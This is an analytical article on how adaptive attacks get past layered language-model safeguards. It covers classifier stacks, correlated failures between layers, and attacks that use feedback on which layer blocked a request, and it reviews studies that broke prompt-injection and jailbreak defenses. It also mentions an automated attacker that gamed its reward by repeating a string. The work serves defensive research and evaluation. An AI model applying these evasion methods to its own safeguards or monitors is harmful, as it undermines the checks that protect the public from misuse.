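# Adaptive attacks on layered language model defenses

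## Layered safeguards and the attackers they face

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory chemistry and find flaws in software, and part of that ability is useful to people who mean harm. Developers train their models to refuse to give such help, but the training is imperfect. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Early jailbreaks took little skill. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues, reports that users could get past the safety rules of GPT-3.5-Turbo by asking it to play a character without constraints.

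Developers of the most capable models have since put further safeguards around the refusal training. The safeguards that a request and its answer must pass form a defense stack, and each safeguard is a layer. Getting past a whole stack is a different problem from fooling the model alone. In *STACK* (2025), an attack study from the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues could identify only a few attacks designed for this problem.

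### One request through the stack

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. The message first reaches an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that can block it before the chatbot writes anything. The classifier scores the message without access to the chatbot's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an input classifier that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built by fine-tuning a language model. They also trained it to block messages that try to agree on a code with the chatbot, or that otherwise arrange for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the question. Such an answer would get past the output classifier, which reads only the chatbot's answers.

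If the message passes, the chatbot reads it together with the rest of the conversation. The defense at this layer is the model's own training, which can lead it to refuse or to give only the harmless part of an answer. Developers can strengthen this defense with adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks so that it resists them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes hostile inputs. Developers can also train in circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful content. McKenzie and colleagues knew of no major developer that had publicly adopted circuit breakers or similar changes to the model's internals by 2025, and guessed that this was because they cause excessive refusals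 and are complicated to implement.

While the chatbot writes, another detector can read its internal activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. OpenAI runs what it calls activation classifiers on Astra for higher-risk uses. When the pattern of activations suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check is complete. Probes are attractive partly because they need little computation. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which added probes, needed less than a fortieth of the extra computation of its classifier-only predecessor.

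The text then goes to the output classifier, which evaluates the answer without access to the question. Users expect to read an answer as the model writes it, so the classifier can't wait for the end. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the finished answer will be harmful given the text so far. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the stream stops. Training worked better when they used the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single crossing ends the answer permanently.

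An output classifier is somewhat less accurate when it can't see the question, because a list of quantities may be harmless in answer to one question and dangerous in answer to another. An exchange classifier resolves such cases by judging the question and answer together, but it also reads text that the attacker wrote. McKenzie and colleagues left exchange classifiers out of their test stack because a phrase that fools the input classifier might fool the exchange classifier too.

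OpenAI instead runs fast classifiers on every conversation with Astra to check only whether the subject touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, a slower reasoning model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

Account monitoring is the last layer and works over a longer period. It can connect requests that look harmless individually and detect repeated attempts, but it often acts after the model has answered. When an account reaches OpenAI's risk thresholds, the company may subject it to deeper automated and sometimes manual review. It can then move the account to stricter blocking, restrict its access to the sensitive capabilities, or ban it. Monitoring also affects the model's refusals, because OpenAI switches Astra to a more conservative refusal boundary for accounts it rates as higher risk.

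### The return condition and its thresholds

McKenzie and colleagues write the core of such a stack as a short formula. Let $m$ be the model and $q$ the user's message, so that $m(q)$ is the model's answer. The input classifier gives the message a score $f_q(q)$ between 0 and 1, and the output classifier gives the answer a score $f_r(m(q))$ on the same scale. With thresholds $t_q$ and $t_r$, the stack returns the answer only if

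$$f_q(q) < t_q \quad \text{and} \quad f_r(m(q)) < t_r,$$

and otherwise returns nothing, or a standard refusal. The model's own refusals sit inside $m(q)$: once a message has passed the input classifier, a polite "no" from the model scores low on the output classifier and reaches the user untouched. An attacker therefore needs three things from one message, namely a low input score, a low output score and an answer that actually helps. Account monitoring has no place in the formula, which treats every message as if it were the first.

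For the third requirement, both McKenzie and colleagues and Xu and colleagues judge the answer against the attacker's original request rather than the disguised version, because a heavily disguised request may produce a compliant answer that has little to do with the original aim. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains the harmful result, so it depends heavily on how the study defines that result. McKenzie and colleagues grade strictly, using a language model to score each answer and counting only those with full marks for being specific and convincing. However, they count a request as broken if any one of many attempts succeeds, and the number of attempts ranges from 40 to 1,000 depending on the attack. Success rates from two studies are hard to compare unless the judge and the number of attempts match.

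Lowering $t_q$ or $t_r$ catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so a developer sets these thresholds according to how much inconvenience to accept. A defense's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Since either classifier can block on its own, the stack's false positive rate is at least as high as that of its strictest layer, and each added layer tends to raise it.

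A laboratory study can tolerate far more refusals of harmless queries than a developer can. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that every stack they compared refused 15% of a set of harmless queries, a figure they call impractically high and favorable to the defender. Part of that set was chosen because models often refuse such queries by mistake, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic would have been lower. A deployable version of the classifiers by Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A stack that is robust at the thresholds used in the study may not be robust at thresholds suitable for deployment.

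Anthropic describes the same tradeoff for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with strong hacking skills. It set the model's cybersecurity classifiers so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. It calls the acceptable requests that this blocks the safety margin, which includes some ordinary defensive work and is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found a similar shift in an outside test of OpenAI's models. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it let through 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Astra therefore blocked almost five times as many harmless requests, which is a real burden for biologists, although the two models differ in more than their thresholds, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the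 tradeoff.

### Universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single attack strategies that work across most or all harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues argue that an expert needs little from a chatbot, while a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs detailed help at many separate steps and can't tell a correct instruction from a wrong one. Such a person therefore needs an attack that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly every question, which in effect removes the model's safeguards.

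OpenAI makes a similar argument about biology. It is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. It also acknowledges that any deep learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where an attacker may need only one answer. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks has four axes: the jailbreak's breadth, how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. But Anthropic reserves the right to raise the grade of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it reveals, for example, a new critical flaw in widely used software. A developer that tests only for universal jailbreaks could miss such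 a jailbreak.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in data that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. The user is the victim, and the harm may be a stolen file or an unauthorized payment. OpenAI uses the term more broadly, to include users' attempts to override a developer's instructions. Gray Swan, a company that sells automated attack testing, ran 1,810 curated injections against Astra with its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

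### What the attacker can change, and what they can see

Curated attacks of this kind are static, meaning that they use the same prompt or method whatever the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against a particular defense. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they become less informative over time. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a fixed set of prompts about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. The prompts came from automated attackers instructed to beat earlier OpenAI models, so the older model's low score was almost guaranteed. To make Astra's high score more reliable, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. Even so, a fixed set of prompts can't include the attacks that someone would devise after testing Astra.

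OpenAI runs a second test in which attackers converse with the model, read its replies and adjust their approach. The scoring is also stricter, because attackers get $n$ attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. Both tests measure the model without its classifiers, so neither gives the success rate of attacks against the full set of safeguards.

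How well an attacker can adapt depends on what they can see, which McKenzie and colleagues sort along two axes. The first is how much of each component is visible. An attacker with black-box access can send requests and see results, but not weights or internal scores, so they learn at most whether a classifier accepted or rejected the text. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights and internal values, so they can tell whether a small change in wording moved the score slightly closer to the threshold. This makes the search for a working attack much faster than it is with black-box access.

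The second axis is whether the attacker can tell the layers apart. In the easiest case, the attacker can run each layer separately. Some developers make this possible for moderation classifiers by selling access to them as a separate service, though an attacker who could query the unguarded model would have no need to attack its classifiers. In the middle case, the attacker has to send everything through the whole stack but can still work out which layer blocked it. A classifier may return a fixed message while the model's own refusals vary in wording, or an early block may come back faster than a late one. McKenzie and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that attackers could infer the same for GPT-5 from side effects. In the hardest case, the attacker learns only that the request failed.

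An attacker who knows which layer blocked an attempt can work on each layer separately, which is easier than trying to beat them all at once. Without that knowledge, an attacker who finds a better way to disguise a request from the input classifier sees no progress while the output classifier keeps blocking the result. That attacker may turn to a transfer attack, developing the attack on a substitute system they control and then using it on the real target. Developers often let hired testers see more of the system than outsiders can. The four private firms that attacked Astra before release could see blocking decisions at different stages of the stack, and OpenAI's internal testers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies.

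### Stacks in use in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both protect their leading models with layered safeguards, mainly against misuse for biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the layers against cyber misuse as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption. OpenAI rates Astra "High" for biology and chemistry and "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It also warns that the checks will sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security work.

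The safeguards also depend on who the user is. Security professionals vetted by OpenAI can get access through a program named Daybreak Blue, and for them Astra's completion rate on writing proof-of-concept exploits rises from 2.4% to 92%. An attacker who takes over one of these accounts faces much more permissive safeguards, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model.

Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as the layers of defense around Fable 5. The cyber classifiers are meant to block ransomware, malware and sabotage of physical infrastructure, along with riskier professional work such as exploit development. According to the model's system card, a detected cyber request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic treats Fable 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons,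 but not new ones. A 2026 Anthropic risk report also lists a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response among the measures for models at the company's third safety level. Google DeepMind had pledged similar defenses when McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

All these stacks use defense in depth, an engineering idea older than language models. It puts several barriers between a hazard and the harm, so that no single failure is enough. The psychologist James Reason, who studied how complex systems break down, gave the idea its usual picture in 1990. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The chance that every barrier fails equals the product of their failure rates only if the failures are independent, and OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".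 But Reason was writing about accidents, in which the holes line up by chance, and an adaptive attacker can keep changing the request until it gets past every barrier.

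## Whether the failures of separate layers are independent

Suppose an input classifier misses a fraction $p_1$ of attacks and an output classifier misses a fraction $p_2$. If they fail independently, both miss a given attack with probability $p_1 p_2$. Two layers that each miss 1 attack in 100 would then let through 1 in 10,000.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 with a single technique that fails with probability 0.01. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than the single technique's failure rate. But if the ten always fail on the same occasions, their combined failure rate stays at 0.1, and the single technique is the better choice.

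### Correcting the product for correlation

Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. Take two layers with the same miss rate $p$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses over some set of attacks. At $r = 0$, knowing that one layer missed an attack tells you nothing about the other. At $r = 1$, they miss exactly the same attacks. The chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

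This follows from coding each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. Each layer's outcome then has variance $p(1-p)$, so the covariance between the two layers is $r\,p(1-p)$, and the probability that both miss is $p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$.

With $p = 0.01$ and independent layers, the joint miss rate is 0.0001. At $r = 0.3$ it is $0.0001 + 0.3 \times 0.0099$, or about 0.0031, which means 31 times as many successful attacks. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few experiments could detect, nearly doubles the joint miss rate, because $p^2$ is so small that a small overlap in what the layers miss is large by comparison. Of the attacks that get past one layer, the other misses a fraction $p + r(1-p)$, or about 0.31 at $r = 0.3$. A second classifier that catches 99% of all attacks would then catch only 69% of those that get past the first.

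A weaker layer can therefore be the better addition if its failures are less correlated with those of the existing layers. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor techniques whose failures correlate weakly with the rest, even over more reliable ones. The formula supports this. If the existing layer misses 1% of attacks, adding an independent layer that misses 5% gives a joint miss rate of 0.05%, while adding one that misses only 1% but whose failures correlate with the first layer's at $r = 0.3$ gives 0.31%.

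Multiplying miss rates is also valid only if each layer can block an attack by itself, which isn't true of some classifiers in current stacks. OpenAI's topic classifiers for Astra send only the conversations they flag to the slower reasoning model, and the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly escalates flagged exchanges. An attack that escapes the screening stage never reaches the more careful one, so the attacker needs to fool only one of the stages. Two independent stages with miss rates of 0.01 each would together miss about 0.02 of attacks. Developers compensate by setting the screening stage to flag far more than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

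### Why a test set doesn't settle the question

The value of $r$ depends on the attacks in the test set as well as on the two classifiers, so a developer can't measure it once and reuse it for any set of attacks. Suppose 98% of the attacks in a test set are crude and both layers catch all of them. The other 2% use a disguise that each layer misses half the time, independently. Each layer then misses 1% of the whole set and both miss 0.5%, so $r$ is about 0.5. An attacker who learns of the disguise will use it every time. On that attacker's messages $r$ is zero, but a quarter of them still get past both layers.

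Layers can fail independently on the attacks that matter and still fail far too often. Averages over a test set measure the risk from someone who draws attacks at random from that set. The risk from an adaptive attacker depends on whether any input passes every layer and still gets a useful answer, and on how long it takes to find. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, its rarity among all possible inputs no longer offers any protection.

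*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests testing defenses for image classifiers by running many attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack did best on it. A defense that stops each of five attacks on 80% of images might stop all five on very few, and that smaller share is closer to how often it would stop a determined attacker.

### The cost of searching

Even if some input gets past every layer, the attacker still has to find it. Suppose two layers each pass 1 candidate message in 100, independently of each other. Then 1 candidate in 10,000 passes both, and an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs about 10,000 tries on average.

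If the attacker also learns which layer blocked each attempt, they can vary one part of the message until it passes the input classifier, which takes about 100 tries. They then keep that part and vary another until the answer passes the output classifier, which takes about 100 more, for a total of about 200. With three layers, the attacker needs about 300 tries instead of a million. The classifiers are the same in both cases, and their decisions on random candidates are just as independent. STACK, the attack by McKenzie and colleagues, exploits this reduction in tries.

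The figure of 200 rests on several assumptions:

- Each try has the same fixed chance of success. People learn from failed attempts, so a skilled attacker should do better than either figure.
- The solved parts combine, so that changing the part aimed at the output classifier doesn't trip the input classifier again.
- The combined message still gets a useful answer from the model.
- Nobody closes the account along the way.

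The second assumption is the most doubtful for language, because the parts of a message affect each other's meaning. But even with considerable interference, the guided search takes far fewer tries than the blind one. If half the changes in the second phase tripped the input classifier again, that phase would take 200 tries instead of 100, for a total of 300. The last assumption matters more to a provider. If each account lasted for 50 blocked attempts, the blind search would use up 200 accounts and the guided search 4.

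If the two layers passed the same candidates more often than chance, with a correlation of $r = 0.3$, about 1 candidate in 330 would pass both. This modest overlap would shorten the blind attacker's search almost as much as knowing which layer blocked each candidate.

### The precedent from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017, attempts to label such images correctly had mostly failed, and several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Their detectors added a second layer to the classifier, much as developers now put classifiers around a chatbot.

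Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. For one detector, Grosse and colleagues had trained a network to put adversarial images in an extra category. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, using its internal values, they succeeded every time. Their attacks distorted the image about 10% more than was needed without the defense.

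Carlini and Wagner's attack on a separate detector, built by Gong and colleagues, is close to what an attacker would like to do to a defense stack. They combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra output, which scored highest exactly when the detector would flag the image. They then ran an ordinary attack on the combined function, aiming for one of the normal digits, so any image that reached the target had both fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. This attack also succeeded every time, even though the detector had caught 98% of the attacks made without knowledge of it. Full knowledge of the detectors helped, but Carlini and Wagner also evaded detectors whose parameters they couldn't access, by training substitutes and transferring the attacks.

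In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defenses might add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each. One of these, feature squeezing, classifies an image alongside two simplified copies, one with fewer colors and one smoothed, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on digits against static attacks. He, Wei and colleagues beat it on every image they tried. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this took 23% more distortion than beating the color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it took less.

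In the second combination, a general classifier voted alongside specialists in easily confused categories. Its designers assumed that an attacker couldn't fool all of them at once, but He and colleagues found images on which the general classifier and every relevant specialist agreed on the same wrong answer. The ensemble made the attack harder, since these images needed 81% more distortion than images that fooled an ordinary classifier, but the changes were still small.

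The third is the most similar to a modern stack. He et al. combined three detectors from different research groups and rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. Fooling the unprotected network took an average distortion of 0.11, while fooling it and evading all three detectors took 0.18, which is still too small to see.

He and colleagues also measured how much the detectors shared weaknesses by trying attacks built against one detector on the others. Attacks on Gong's detector fooled Metzen's 43% of the time and Feinman's 96% of the time. Attacks on Feinman's detector carried over least, fooling Gong's 21% of the time and Metzen's 18%. They offer this overlap as the reason the ensemble was weak. It is probably only part of the reason, since Gong's and Metzen's detectors each stopped about four-fifths of the attacks made against Feinman's. An attacker who optimizes against the highest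 of the three scores also doesn't need attacks to carry over, because the search itself looks for images that fool all three detectors.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later examined thirteen defenses, nearly all of which their designers had already evaluated against adaptive attacks. The team still substantially weakened all thirteen, including three more ensembles. In one ensemble, each network learned a slightly different task so that an attack on one wouldn't carry over to the rest. The ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. Another had three networks of different numerical precision vote on the answer, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

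The remaining ensemble is the most direct test of engineered independence, because its designers had trained the networks to make diverse predictions. They reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same networks and limit on distortion but searched harder. Larger steps reduced accuracy to 26%, and running the search for 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Repeating the search from several starting points brought it to 7%, and adding a different attack method brought it to 0%. The ensemble had seemed robust because the original search stopped too early. A developer who tests a stack with a weak search could make the same mistake and credit the result to diverse layers.

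Tramèr and colleagues also broke a detector that used two tests with conflicting requirements. One rejected images whose classification changed under random noise, which happens when an image lies too close to the boundary between categories. The other rejected images that lay too far from the boundary. They started with a strong adversarial image and searched along the line between it and the original. Trying 1,000 points on the line was slow and sometimes failed, because the acceptable stretch could lie within a ten-thousandth of the line's length from one end. So they checked which test had failed to decide which way to move, halving the interval each time. Evenly spaced guesses would need more than 10,000 points to find a stretch that small, while halving needs about 14. The detector caught none of the attacks, and the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. Satisfying one test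 tended to violate the other, so they could not beat each test separately and combine the solutions, but knowing which test had failed was enough to find images that passed both.

Not every defense collapsed. The accuracy of one that used adversarially trained detectors to choose and check the label fell from 55% to 37%, and further searching barely changed it. Standard adversarial training without the detectors still did better.

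These results only partly apply to chatbots. The attackers usually had white-box access and could adjust pixels by tiny amounts along the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. A chatbot user changes whole words and may see only a refusal. The user also needs a correct and detailed answer, whereas many of the image studies could count any wrong label as success. The image results are therefore weak evidence of how many hours an attack on a deployed stack would take, but much better evidence that a miss rate measured on static attacks can be almost irrelevant to an adaptive attack, even when the designers combined layers specifically to avoid shared failures.

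### Measured dependence in language model defenses

Fewer direct measurements exist for language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared three detectors on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which human testers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two were external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third its size. The last was a linear probe that read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model. Anthropic's researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, so that none gained an advantage by being stricter.

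The probe and the larger external classifier ranked the jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two external classifiers did, as measured by Spearman correlation, which compares orderings instead of raw scores. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two external classifiers. The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching the larger classifier, so the gain came from combining two detectors of similar strength that made different mistakes.

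This is good evidence that what a detector reads affects which attacks it misses, because the probe learned from a subset of the external classifiers' training exchanges. It doesn't give a value of $r$ for the formula, though. Spearman correlation covers the whole ranking, while joint misses depend only on the attacks that both detectors score below their thresholds. Two detectors could rank most attempts differently and still both miss attacks that use one disguise. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to report its success rate, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

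The exchanges were also a static test, because nobody had revised the attacks after seeing how the probe and classifier responded together. When a system averages two scores, an attacker only has to get the average below the threshold, and one very low score can do that even when the other is high. Anthropic separately had people attack a complete system of this kind, and the results are better evidence of its robustness than the correlation is.

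Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report how much each defense they tested reduced the attack success rate, alone and in combination, so their results can be compared with the product rule. They surveyed 19 attacks and 15 defenses, and tested defenses that check the user's message, rewrite it, or check the answer. Their main comparisons used five attacks against two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Each attack had a fixed budget of 5 to 80 attempts per harmful goal, and a single success counted as a break.

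LlamaGuard and WildGuard, two freely available classifiers, reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% when checking answers. If they failed independently, the pair would leave $0.330 \times 0.292$, or 9.6%, of the original attack success. In the measured results, the pair left 16.3%. The table repeats this calculation for other combinations. Luo and Han don't compute the values in its middle column. Each is the product of the single-defense results, except in the last row, where it is the product of the measured results of the two pairs.

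| Combination | Attack success left if independent | Attack success left, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard, on messages | 37.2% | 30.4% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard, on messages | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| LlamaGuard and WildGuard, on answers | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on answers | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| LlamaGuard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on answers | 3.2% | 13.3% |
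| Two classifiers on messages, then two on answers | 2.9% | 5.4% |

The three answer classifiers fell furthest short of what independence would predict. All are language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that judge the same text. Together they left four times as much attack success as predicted, and adding GuardReasoner to the first two reduced attack success by only 3 percentage points. Spreading classifiers across messages and answers left less attack success, but still almost twice the predicted amount.

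The exception is the perplexity filter, which flags statistically unlikely text, such as the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. It did better alongside PromptGuard than independence would predict. A likely explanation is that it caught one family of attacks that PromptGuard tended to miss. On its own it was one of the weaker message filters in the study, reducing attack success by only 19.2%, so a developer who ranked defenses by individual performance might have discarded it.

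For LlamaGuard and WildGuard, the version of the formula for unequal miss rates gives an $r$ of about 0.3. I wouldn't rely on that number, in a safety case or elsewhere, because the inputs are average reductions over five attacks and two models, not miss rates on single messages. The multiple attempts make it even less reliable. The comparison does support the rough size of the effect and the difference between similar and dissimilar defenses.

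Luo and Han chose five attacks for their success against undefended models and did not adapt them to the defenses they tested. They acknowledge that this selection may leave out attacks aimed at particular defenses. They classify even the attack named Adaptive as a transfer attack, prepared on a substitute model. Their strongest stack reduced attack success by 97.4% on the older models, 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also rejected about 8% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound risky, none of which the newer models had rejected without it. Stacking clearly helps against attackers who reuse published methods, but these results can't show how much of that protection would remain against an attacker who targets the stack itself.

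### Where the dependence comes from

Shared training data is the most obvious cause of shared failures. Anthropic's earlier input and output classifiers both learned from synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. If the list omits a subject, or the examples never include some kind of disguise, both classifiers may have the same gap. But the probe learned from the same source and still made more distinctive errors, so detectors trained on the same data don't necessarily fail together.

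Layers that share a base model or training method can also fail together. Carlini and Wagner relied on the fact that an adversarial image for one network often fools another, even when the two learned from different data in different ways. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models safe against seven general conditions under which they might fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels shared almost all of their weaknesses, because all three build on the same standard pretraining and fine-tuning. Methods that act on a model's internal representations, such as circuit breakers, had a different pattern of weaknesses.

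Their analysis is theoretical and mostly concerns models that develop dangerous aims, so developers can't use it to predict which jailbreaks two filters will both miss. It does give developers a reason to check how a new layer was made before counting it as separate protection. A probe, for instance, is independent of the external classifiers in one respect but depends on the protected model. Disguising a request so that the model doesn't recognize it as harmful might weaken both the model's refusal and the probe's signal, although the model still has to understand the request well enough to answer it.

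Layers can also overlap in what they read. For example, an input classifier and an exchange classifier both read the user's message. The overlap is smaller when one classifier reads only the message and another reads only the answer, but their inputs are still not fully separate, because the attacker can use the message to control how the model phrases its answer.

Even well-separated classifiers usually run on the same software. Anthropic's researchers found during development and testing that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks. A bug that lets text bypass the classifiers, or passes them only part of it, can defeat several layers at once, and measuring the correlation between their scores would not reveal it.

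Feedback to the attacker can make layers fail together even when they have nothing in common. A provider can reduce this feedback by returning the same message after the same delay whichever layer blocked the request. The attacker then needs something closer to the 10,000-try search, but legitimate users learn less about why their request failed. An attacker can still train substitute classifiers and get feedback from those, as Carlini and Wagner did with detectors in 2017.

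## Adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses

By 2025 researchers had published many defenses for language models, but had tested most of them only with static attacks or generic algorithms run with little compute. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) picked twelve of these defenses and adapted an attack to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

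The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Carlini and Tramèr, who had previously broken defenses for image classifiers. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2026. Two of the twelve defenses target jailbreaks and ten target prompt injection, so the results apply more directly to agents that read untrusted data than to chatbots meant to withhold dangerous information.

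### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method for generating new ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense can't count as robust if it fails against any version of this loop. The attacker does much of the adapting by changing how candidates are scored. If a detector guards the model, for example, the attacker can give a candidate a higher score both for lowering the detector's confidence and for getting the model to act.

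In the gradient version, the attacker uses the model's internal values to estimate which word substitutions would make the wanted answer more likely. Text consists of whole tokens, so the attacker has to round each estimate to a real token, which may lose the benefit. The method also takes many queries. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the standard algorithm, uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a 20-token suffix. The team used the gradient version on only one defense and generally recommends methods that work directly on text.

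The reinforcement learning version trained a second language model to write the attacks. In each session, the model sent a candidate attack to the defended system, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 sessions for each example, then updated the model's weights to reinforce its attempts in the sessions that did better than the others. The attacking model had no safety training, and the team gave it the methods section of each defense's paper.

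This kind of attacker can also learn to get a high score without defeating the defense. Against StruQ, the goal was to make the model print a particular phrase, and the attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. These attacks scored well but provided no information about the defense. The team therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

Evolutionary search improves candidate attacks without changing the attacking model's weights. It stores past candidates, sorted by length and diversity to preserve a range of styles, and shows a selection to Gemini 2.5 Pro with notes on how each one did. Gemini writes eight new candidates at a time. After each trial, a separate critic model grades the result from 1 to 10. Without these grades, all failed candidates would rank equally, and the search would be guessing until one succeeded. The search could use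 up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

The team ran the human version of the attack as an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant in data an agent would read, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their text. Each successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so people kept refining attacks that already worked. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense.

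### How the defenses did

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with tools such as email and a calendar comes across planted instructions while working on a user's task. The team chose 80 AgentDojo scenarios. They tested the two jailbreak defenses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

For defenses tested on AgentDojo, the static figures in the table are the success rates of the benchmark's built-in attack. The protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except that MELON's figures are for Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign is itself a model. RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ were tested on other benchmarks and have no comparable static figure.

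| Type | Defense | Static attack, or original report | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | – | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% (reported) | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
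| Detector | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Near zero (reported) | Above 80% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

Some of these defenses did little even against the static attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 30% of the time with no defense and 28% with Spotlighting or Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues quote static rates as low as 1% for the prompting defenses, which matches the figure for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against injections. The adaptive attack therefore revealed weaknesses in some defenses that had looked strong, such as PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, and in others that a static test on another model would also have shown to be weak.

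The prompting defenses only add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data to keep the model focused on it. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. Many successful injections were instead written to look like a necessary step in that task, so reminding the model of the task doesn't rule them out. RPO uses gradients to find a protective instruction for the model. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

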